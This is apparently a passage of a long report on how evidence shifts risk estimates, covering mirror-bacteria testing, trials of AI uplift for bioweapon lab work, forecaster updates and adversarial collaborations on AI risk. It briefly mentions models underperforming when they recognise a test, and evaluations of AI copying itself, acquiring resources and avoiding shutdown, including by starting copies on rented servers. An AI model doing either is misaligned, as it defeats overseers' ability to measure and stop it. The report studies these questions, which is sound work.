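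The sceptics' conditions are no clearer than those of the people they criticise. The speaker at the workshop thought the danger was "likely much lower than has been argued" and that much more research should come before anyone considered a moratorium. But the speaker didn't specify in the slides what result would justify one, so a government following this advice could still be waiting for enough research when someone made the organism.

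### When the best test is too dangerous to run

A warning about a danger can block the research that would lower estimates of it. The most direct way to learn whether mirror bacteria can spread is to make some and watch, but the 38 scientists asked people not to make them. Opponents of the polyoma experiment went to court over a similar worry in 1977, and in July 2026 the U.S. Government declared that some life sciences research should not happen "in any circumstance".

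That doesn't make the ban a mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that mirror bacteria could cause a global catastrophe, and a 1% chance that they would escape during a test. The test would then carry a one in 1,000 chance of global catastrophe. Adamala and colleagues also think the benefits of mirror bacteria are small, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways. Most people would reasonably prefer to stay uncertain rather than run the test.

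One possible reply is to make the organism in a weakened form, as biologists did with K-12. Researchers could design mirror bacteria to need a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature. Adamala and colleagues reject this because mutations or human error could defeat the safeguard, and someone with the bacterium could remove it fairly easily. Others could also copy the published method. K-12 was already familiar when researchers weakened it, whereas the first weakened mirror bacterium would give people most of what they needed to make a dangerous one.

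Proceeding in stages that stop well short of a living cell is safer. At the workshop, James Smith, one of the 38 signers, wanted unambiguous technical milestones at which researchers would stop and weigh the evidence. According to the National Academies, Andrew Ellington suggested that a mirror ribosome, the machine that would make mirror proteins, might be a red line. But Zhu has been trying to build a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016 and expects it to speed up drug discovery. A red line there would end a medically promising project, so the two sides would need to agree on what evidence would let it go ahead.

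Indirect tests are the remaining option, and Adamala and colleagues support some of them, including studies of how immune systems react to mirror molecules. Such tests will often be weak, because a dangerous organism could easily pass a test of a few of its parts. Several together can still be informative, since five independent passes on tests as weak as the one described earlier would lower a 10% estimate to about 2%. But if all five depend on the assumption that a whole cell behaves like its parts, an error in that assumption could let a dangerous organism pass them all. The estimate should then stay much closer to 7.4%, the result of a single pass.

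Researchers can work out this limit in advance and publish it. If the estimate can't fall below 2% because the tests that could lower it further are too dangerous to run, they should say so. Otherwise outsiders will wonder why years of good results never bring it any lower, and may not know whether the reason is the limit on testing or evidence of harm.

The limit also affects how governments should write the rules. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting early on legislation and treaties because they take so long, and changing them later could take just as long. Adamala and colleagues want any controls reviewed regularly because science may open new routes to mirror life, but such discoveries would mostly justify tightening the controls. A treaty could ban whole mirror organisms indefinitely and still list the results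 that would loosen controls on mirror genes and proteins, which researchers can study without creating anything alive.

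## What have trials of AI help with biology done to risk estimates?

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so biologists can test only its parts. But AI models that might help someone make a biological weapon already exist, so researchers can give them to volunteers and measure the difference they make. Specialists use "uplift" to mean the extra success people have with AI compared with using only the internet. Since 2023, the evidence on uplift has been mixed.

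### The first warnings

In 2023 Soice and colleagues ran a classroom exercise in which people questioned chatbots about dangerous pathogens. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), they concluded that language models would put "pandemic-class agents" within reach of many more people, including some with almost no laboratory training. But the exercise had no comparison group using only the internet, so it couldn't show how much the chatbots had added.

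*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, compared attack plans that volunteers made with and without a chatbot. According to Walsh (2024), 15 groups of three people planned attacks, with each group assigned one of four scenarios. Every group could use the internet, and two groups in each scenario also had a chatbot. RAND found no significant difference in the quality of the plans. If chatbots made no difference to quality, chance would still produce a gap at least as big as the one RAND saw about 64% of the time. No group produced a workable plan, according to DailyAI.

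RAND announced that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". Walsh thought this might be an overstatement, because the study tested only planning. With just 15 groups, the study could also have missed anything short of a very large effect. Mouton, who led it, warned that later models might provide the knowledge that the tested models lacked.

Later models improved quickly. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Results from tests of planning also began to change. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 trial by Anthropic in which 30 experts got no significant help. In a later controlled trial, people using Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it.

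### A forecast that came true early

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. It asked them to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

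The institute also asked for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some other event does or does not happen. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test by early 2026. An expert who gave both this figure and the overall estimate of 0.3% must have thought AI had at most a 20% chance of doing so, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. Most participants expected it to happen after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that o3 had reached that level by April 2025, within months of the survey.

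Anyone who still accepted the 1.5% figure should then have raised their risk estimate fivefold. The institute's summary gives no new estimates from these participants, but the institute later surveyed another 77 forecasters about a slightly broader event in the same year. Their median estimate was again 0.3%.

The forecasters in the two samples may have held different views, or they may have decided, after a model passed the test, that passing it meant less than they had assumed. That judgement could be sound, but it would have been more convincing if they had made it before they knew the result. A conditional forecast is of little use as a warning if people can reinterpret the condition once a model meets it.

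GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* used the results of capability tests to estimate that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Eleven outside reviewers gave similar medians, although every forecast was highly uncertain.

The institute's experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders.

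The 0.4% estimate applies only if both safeguards are in place. It isn't an estimate of the current risk, because it assumes a law that the United States doesn't have. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported in August 2026 that the US government had cast doubt on an existing screening policy and still hadn't issued the replacement due a year earlier.

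### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Someone can answer questions about laboratory work well and still be unable to do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a laboratory to work alone on five tasks. The tasks represented parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

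The main outcome, which the team had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The staff judging the work didn't know which group it came from.

Other results slightly favoured AI. In one core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The gap just missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Across the tasks, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than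 the main outcome.

The trial was also less powerful than planned. The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The counts, four against five, are a little more than twice as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the odds, and about six times as likely as if it tripled them. So the trial is good evidence against the large effect that many people expected, but weak evidence against a modest one.

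Hong and colleagues concluded that mid-2025 models gave novices a modest benefit but did not substantially help them complete complex laboratory work. They warned against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. They had supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find, but the trial lasted only eight weeks. A real attacker might have more time and more practice with AI.

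In a commentary published by METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors concluded that the risk was lower than most experts had inferred from tests of the models alone. The author still thought policymakers should look at all the evidence, because the trial covered only novices and many of them may have been slow to learn to use AI well.

### How far the forecasters moved

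Before anyone knew the result, the trial's organisers asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports predictions from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| Median prediction | Would finish with the internet alone | Would finish with AI as well |
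|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists did worst, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard their work is for beginners, but 17 people are too few to be sure. Even the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues questioned the same people twice, so the fall can't come from a change in who answered, apart from the 12 who dropped out before the second survey. But the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, and there was no comparison group that hadn't, so some may have moved closer to the others' estimates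 rather than responding to the evidence.

The reduction could not have been much larger, though it looks small for such a surprising result. The estimate covered laboratory accidents and attacks without AI as well as attacks by novices using AI. If a forecaster at 0.3% attributed a third of that risk to novices with AI, even a trial that proved AI useless to novices should have lowered the estimate only to 0.2%.

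Parry and colleagues also asked what would raise the estimates, by having forecasters imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group finished, the forecasters' median risk estimate was 0.7%. If half the participants finished, it was 1.3%. This comes close to a precommitted falsifier, since it gives an observation, a threshold and a change in the estimate. Forecasters would also find a result about what people can do in a laboratory harder to reinterpret than a score on a written test.

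### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

Some people took the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain only through practice. If so, better chatbots would not help novices much. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which gave this view some support.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans challenged this reading in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). With others from SecureBio and RAND, they went through the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks, which began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people as getting this step right, but only 12 of them went on to succeed, suggesting that most had failed at the later lab work.

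The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 people had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was 41%, rather than the 21% you get by counting all 56. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models no longer made several of the important mistakes.

If better models had given a correct plan to all 60 people who reached this step, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who got the plan right despite poor advice may also have been better at lab work. This was also only one of three core tasks. But the calculation shows that the trial's result depended partly on the models' errors, which developers can fix.

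SecureBio's work depends on biological threats being serious, so outsiders should check whether it is explaining away a reassuring result. The objection from Rodriguez and colleagues does resemble the defensive replies described earlier, in which people answer a good result by saying the next version will be more dangerous. But they based it on counts from the notebooks, and it leads to a testable prediction that a repeat with 2026 models could find a bigger effect. The forecasters expected little change, with a median prediction that 7% of the AI group would finish in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030.

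Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' inexperience. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which makes their view worth hearing, but the virologists who predicted the trial's results so badly were experienced too.

### What stronger models can do

Newer evidence is mostly about work done on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI beat novices without it on seven of eight sets of biology tasks, and beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate overall as those without it, and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. The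 models working alone often outperformed the novices using them.

Scores on knowledge tests have kept rising. On a test about laboratory work with human pathogens, where a score of 31% beats the median expert, every model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scored between 48% and 61%. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute also found stronger performance on biology questions, but that the models it tested still struggled to complete a whole design task.

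These results raise the chance that a new laboratory trial would find a larger effect, but they can't replace one. Forecasters have seen that a model can outscore virologists on written tests without helping novices finish the laboratory work. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. Test scores can also understate the risk, because a model that recognises a test may underperform, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out.

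Novices may also be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university training could benefit more, because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for risky biological research, according to Gounder (2026). METR's author thinks trials with teams of experts are essential but much harder to run. A small effect on novices is therefore weak evidence about the danger from trained people.

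Opinion remains divided. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) notes that quite a few scientists consider existing precautions sufficient.

### Safeguards that are easier to add than remove

AI companies have to choose safeguards while this dispute continues. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the novice trial, with stricter protections than any of its earlier models, including security measures to prevent theft of the model and filters to block requests for help with weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined that Opus 4 had reached the danger threshold that required these protections, but its policy also required them for models that it could not yet show were far enough below the threshold.

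Under this rule, uncertainty leads to more protection. Hong and colleagues' result would not have been enough to reverse the decision, because their range for the effect of AI extended up to 2.62 times. However, Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold.

The current policy is less flexible. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of biological weapon. Anthropic says it will maintain "equally or more robust measures over time" for such models. This commitment includes no trial result that would allow weaker measures. Anthropic also says in the policy that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

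*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also lists a 2026 model that stayed in the "High" risk category even though its developer called its biological uplift only "modest".

Next year's model will probably be at least as helpful as today's, so a trial showing that today's model is dangerously helpful will probably still apply, but one showing that it is harmless may not. This is a good reason to treat the two kinds of evidence differently. Removing protections after a good result would save little if the company had to restore them a few months later.

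But protections that never loosen have drawbacks. Filters sometimes block legitimate scientific questions, and outsiders can't tell whether a company keeps them because it still believes in the danger or because its policy has no way of removing them. Anthropic could address this uncertainty while leaving its protections in place, by publishing a lower estimate in the regular reports on the overall level of risk that its policy now requires.

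A company can also loosen its promises for reasons unrelated to the danger. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. Its main argument was that pausing alone would let less careful competitors take the lead, so the change should not be read as a lower risk estimate. Williams and Freund think openly dropping the promise is better than keeping one the company wouldn't follow, though they note that some people lost trust in Anthropic's commitments.

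Companies can also change the thresholds. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological weapons, saying the new wording would better track the threat it was worried about (Anthropic 2026). That may be an improvement, but if a model falls below a revised threshold, the company should say whether that is because of new evidence or the new wording.

### How quickly reassurance expires

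Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. Four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial alone, so the result was already about older models when most people first read it.

Suppose each new generation of models has a one in four chance of being good enough to overturn a reassuring result. After three generations, the chance that the result still holds is 42%. Someone who lowered an estimate because of the original trial should gradually raise it again as new models appear, unless new trials are also reassuring. They could have predicted this rise only by assuming that nobody would run more trials.

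The trial's findings about people working without AI will last longer. About 93% of those using only the internet failed to finish, even with a laboratory and materials provided, and new AI models don't change that. METR's author points out that experts had disagreed sharply about how well novices could do without AI. The trial gives a tentative answer, which future trials can use as a baseline.

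METR's author proposes running large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for each new model in between. The schedule only works if safeguards can be tightened after a model's release, which rules out models that anyone can download and keep. The novice trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to some major biology tests for AI, but it took a team of four more than a year. The author thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money.

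The author also suggests that a rise of 15 percentage points in novices' success would matter. A trial the size of the first one would probably detect a rise from about 5% to 20%. Its organisers could also agree beforehand how far a smaller rise should lower the risk estimate, and for how many months or new models the lower estimate would stand.

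## Do adversarial collaborations change estimates of risk?

When SecureBio's researchers reread the novices' notebooks, outsiders couldn't be sure that people with the opposite view would have counted the same things. An adversarial collaboration removes some of that doubt because people who disagree settle what would count as evidence, then design and run a study together. If one of them then lowers a risk estimate, outsiders know that neither side chose the test alone.

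### How rivals run a study together

Psychologists first used the method on much smaller questions. In 1988 Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who disagreed about whether people work harder towards goals they helped to set, published experiments they had designed together. Daniel Kahneman later popularised the method as "adversarial collaboration". In 2001 he and Ralph Hertwig published a joint test of a well-known reasoning error, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. After reading about an outspoken woman who cares about social justice, many people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought the error would disappear if researchers worded the question clearly and asked how many women out of 100 fitted each description, while Kahneman thought it would often survive.

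Their paper also proposed rules for other people who wanted to try the method. In outline:

1. A critic who is tempted to attack a paper proposes a joint study instead, and both sides choose an arbiter.
2. Each side names results that would change its mind at least somewhat, and says how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes this down.
3. The arbiter controls the data.
4. Everyone accepts that the first study will probably be inconclusive. Each side may then propose another experiment.
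5. They publish one paper together, with short separate discussions if they still disagree. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter can publish with the other.

Under the second rule, each side comes close to specifying in advance what result would prove it wrong. Under the fourth, people who object to a result have to turn their objection into an experiment. Neither Hertwig nor Kahneman conceded.

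Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock have since argued that scientists should use the method much more widely. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, point out that teams analysing the same data often reach different conclusions, and that rivals may use the same word for different things without noticing. Registering a plan in advance doesn't solve this, because researchers can register one that favours the answer they expect. An opponent helping to write the plan is likely to object to such a bias.

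Isch and colleagues also asked 29 people from 13 of these projects about their experience. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side over their own, and five complained that their opponents had not moved far enough. One arbiter had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results hadn't justified a complete change, because both sides had tended to exaggerate beforehand.

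In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, 2025), researchers with rival views ran two studies with 6,181 people to test whether conservatives, political extremists or neither group are slower to update on evidence. The title of an earlier version ended "The Answer Depends on the Question".

Almost everyone in Isch and colleagues' survey said they would collaborate with an opponent again, and most thought the work was better than their usual research. But everyone who answered had finished or nearly finished a project. Without answers from people who gave up, the survey probably makes the method look more pleasant and productive than it is.

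### Two theories of consciousness

The best-known recent example concerns how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this process. In integrated information theory, consciousness is a kind of highly interconnected activity, which the theory's supporters expect to find mainly towards the back of the brain.

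Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions in advance, and researchers committed to neither theory ran the experiments. The group, called the Cogitate Consortium, showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each while recording their brain activity with three methods. It published the results in *Nature* in 2025.

Workspace supporters had predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The second burst was mostly missing, and the prefrontal cortex held information about only some features of the pictures. Supporters of integrated information theory had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised as long as the picture was visible. Some activity there lasted that long, but the consortium did not find lasting synchronisation.

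Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of each pointed to its successful predictions and questioned whether the experiment could have detected the missing effects. Outside the collaboration, the argument became more bitter. After the first results came out in 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a separate collaboration on consciousness, helps explain why failed predictions can change so little. Rival theories often try to explain different things, so an experiment that directly tests one may have little to do with another. Supporters of the second theory then need extra assumptions to make any prediction, and they have little confidence in that prediction.

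Suppose a supporter is 90% sure of a theory and thinks a certain result has a 60% chance of appearing if the theory is true and a 50% chance if it is false. If the result doesn't appear, the supporter's confidence should fall only to about 88%. If the supporter had given the result a 95% chance under the theory, their confidence should fall to about 47%. Rivals therefore need to write down how confident they are in each prediction as well as its direction. Otherwise an outsider can't tell whether someone who barely changes their mind after a failed prediction is being stubborn or reasonable.

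### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). It brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI to find out why experts and superforecasters still disagreed so much after an earlier forecasting tournament. Some readers of the tournament's results thought the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments.

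Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. All 22 estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction and any collapse that would keep the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

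The project ran through April and May. The sceptics read essays making the case for worry and questioned outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when discussions on the project's online forum became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

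At the end, both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well. But the sceptics' median estimate had risen only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The worried group's median therefore went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times.

Even this small convergence owed little to the debate. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs.

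| Before | After | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | More weight on AI taking over without killing everyone |
| 60% | 30% | Growing public concern, which made a slowdown of AI research more likely |
| 25% | 20% | People were taking the danger more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | Humans' record of driving related species extinct was less bleak than it had seemed |
| 21% | 18% | Likely regulation, which the first estimate had left out |
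| 4% | 2.4% | None |

Three of the six credited the response of governments or the public. GPT-4 had just come out, and during the project many leading figures in AI signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. These three thought people had become more likely to control the danger, so their estimates should rise again if the expected controls don't appear. Only the participant who started at 65% cited the project's own discussions as a reason. That person had mostly moved probability from extinction to a takeover that people survive, which should only slightly reassure someone who cares about both outcomes.

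The group's median fell from 25% to 20% because one person, shown in the third row, changed their estimate. With 11 people, the median is the sixth-highest estimate. The sceptics' figures are just as fragile, since their median rose slightly but their average fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

One sceptic started with an estimate of 0.000001% but saw about a 50% chance of changing it within seven years, almost certainly upwards. That meant the estimate was already too low, so the sceptic multiplied it by ten. Few people in the study gave such a clear reason for a change, and this change needed no new evidence about AI.

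### How much is a question worth?

The institute also wanted to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's estimate of the main risk. Participants and staff proposed about 250, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. For each of the most promising, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely they would then think a catastrophe was.

A crux can matter in two ways. An event might be alarming but so unlikely that nobody expects to learn much by waiting for it, or it might be likely but barely change anyone's mind. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore measured the value of information, which combines the size of each possible change with its probability. If U is the catastrophe and C is a "yes" to the crux, the formula is:

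VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Forecasters often score a prediction by taking the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. KL(p, q) is how much better a person would score on average by predicting p instead of q, if p is right. The value of information is therefore how much a person expects their score to improve from learning the answer to the crux.

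Someone who puts the risk at 25% might see a 20% chance that a crux will lower their estimate to 6.2% and an 80% chance that it will raise it to 29.7%. The average is still 25%, as it has to be. Using logarithms to base 10, the large fall has a divergence of 0.0536 and the small rise has one of 0.0025. Weighting these by their probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.244 to the same person, so the crux is worth about 5% as much.

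The best question on the list was worth about that much to the median worried participant. It was worth nearly 10% to the median sceptic, but the sceptics had less to learn because they were already almost certain. Several popular topics were worth nothing to the median person in either group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before releasing them.

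A question can be informative to two people without bringing them together, so the institute also measured the value of discrimination. This begins with the disagreement between two people whose estimates are a and b:

D = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

The value of discrimination is today's D minus the average D the two people should expect after learning the answer to the crux. It is positive if the answer should bring them closer together on average and negative if it should drive them apart. The two may disagree about how likely a "yes" is, so the institute combined their odds by multiplying them and taking the square root.

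Suppose Alice is 99% sure that AI will match human abilities and puts the risk of doom at 60% whether or not it does. Bob thinks such AI has only a 1% chance of arriving. He would put the risk at 60% if it arrived and 0.4% if it didn't, so his overall estimate is about 1%. Their disagreement today is 1.28. It would vanish if the AI arrived and grow to 1.53 if it didn't. Their combined probability that it will arrive is 50%, so their expected disagreement is about 0.77. The value of discrimination is the expected drop of about 0.51, which is 40% of their original disagreement.

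### The best crux closed a twentieth of the gap

No question about AI in the real study came close to 40% for a typical pair. The best shared crux was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. It was the most useful question for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a worried participant.

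Resolving this crux would be expected to remove 5.35% of the disagreement between the middle-ranked pair, whom the institute calls Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

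A "yes" would drive Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The expected narrowing comes entirely from a "no", after which Yael would relax a little. Their combined probability of a "yes" is about 22%, so the average gap afterwards would be about 21.7 points. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently by taking 5.35% off the original gap.)

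Even that small reduction depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about what METR will find. If both accepted Yael's 31.5% probability of a "yes", Yael's possible later estimates would average 22.9%, the same as today, and neither would expect the gap to shrink. Blake thinks a "yes" is less likely, so he expects Yael's estimate to fall to about 21.1% on average. A crux narrows a gap like theirs, measured in percentage points, only if the result surprises one of them more than they expect.

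The sceptics' low estimates also limited how far they could expect to move. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes", but gave that answer only a 1% chance, where the rule about expected estimates would have allowed up to 10%. The worried participants disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming sooner, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

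Several cruxes together might close more of the gap. If ten unrelated questions each closed 5% of whatever gap remained, they would close about 40% of the original gap. But the institute didn't ask how people would respond to combinations of answers, and many of its questions overlap. For example, an AI that can copy itself and avoid being shut down is probably also good at writing software.

### What has happened to the METR question

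The question could resolve "yes" whenever an evaluator publishes the finding, but it can't officially resolve "no" until the end of 2030, so the worried group has no reason yet to lower its estimate by the full amount. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *RepliBench* that leading models could do many of the separate tasks involved in copying themselves, such as renting computers from cloud companies, but struggled to pass identity checks and keep copies running. In August 2025 METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to be capable of copying itself and surviving on its own.

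Both results favoured the sceptics at the time, but the models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the results are a poor guide to them and don't justify recording an early "no".

Evaluators may also disagree about what counts as a "yes". An AI could avoid being shut down by renting servers from several companies and starting a new copy whenever one stops. Breaking into a secure data centre and hiding there would be much harder. The question requires a demonstration in realistic conditions but doesn't specify which of these feats is enough. If evaluators reach different conclusions, a panel of experts will try to work out what most evaluators believe.

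One sceptic, James, explained in 2023 why a "yes" might not worry him much. The AI might only barely have the abilities, for example, and the discovery might prompt people to improve safeguards. Because he raised these objections in advance, nobody can accuse him of inventing them to explain away a "yes".

### Waiting for friends to change their minds

For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group's question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say that their estimates had halved. The median worried participant gave this a 20% chance and would lower their own estimate of the risk to 6% if it happened. The median sceptic's estimate would not change. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or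 more. If that happened, the median sceptic would raise their own estimate to 1%.

Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants treated a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. This is sensible if the peers judge the evidence independently. But if the five researchers also watch one another, three of them might lower their estimates because of one person's discovery, and their followers would count that discovery three times. Or all five might wait for someone else to lower their estimate first.

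The answer to the question about the five researchers would also probably widen the gap between the groups. Riley, a worried participant, started at 30% and would fall to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates, but rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates, so Riley would most likely move further from Claire.

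A well-known researcher who lowers an estimate could still convince some people. Claire had almost no room to become less worried. The change should matter most to undecided outsiders, but the study had few of them because the institute had looked for two groups who strongly disagreed.

### Agreement about a longer period

The groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a severe fall in human well-being. The median estimate of the chance that at least one would happen was 40% in the worried group and 30% among the sceptics. The worried group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole thousand years. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the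 sceptics' was 2450.

Several of the sceptics considered even a 1% risk high. One said that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. A government official who saw only the sceptics' 0.12% estimate could easily conclude that they thought AI was safe.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about how to predict unusual events. Sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong to cause extinction, and that long theoretical arguments rarely prove correct, while worried participants thought that survival would require a long series of successes. Observations of AI by 2030 were unlikely to settle which starting point was better.

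### How far to trust the study

The study was small, and Open Philanthropy, which funded it, also recommended or approved many of the worried participants. The institute deliberately chose people who disagreed, so the two medians don't show what AI researchers or forecasters in general believe. No comparison group spent the same two months reading the news without debating, so the study can't show how much the debate changed anyone's estimate.

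People's statements about how they would change their minds may be unreliable too. When worried participants spent about ten minutes on a question about AI causing two escalating disasters, their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe if those disasters happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, their median estimate was 17%, lower than their starting point. They also often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates that spring because of the political response.

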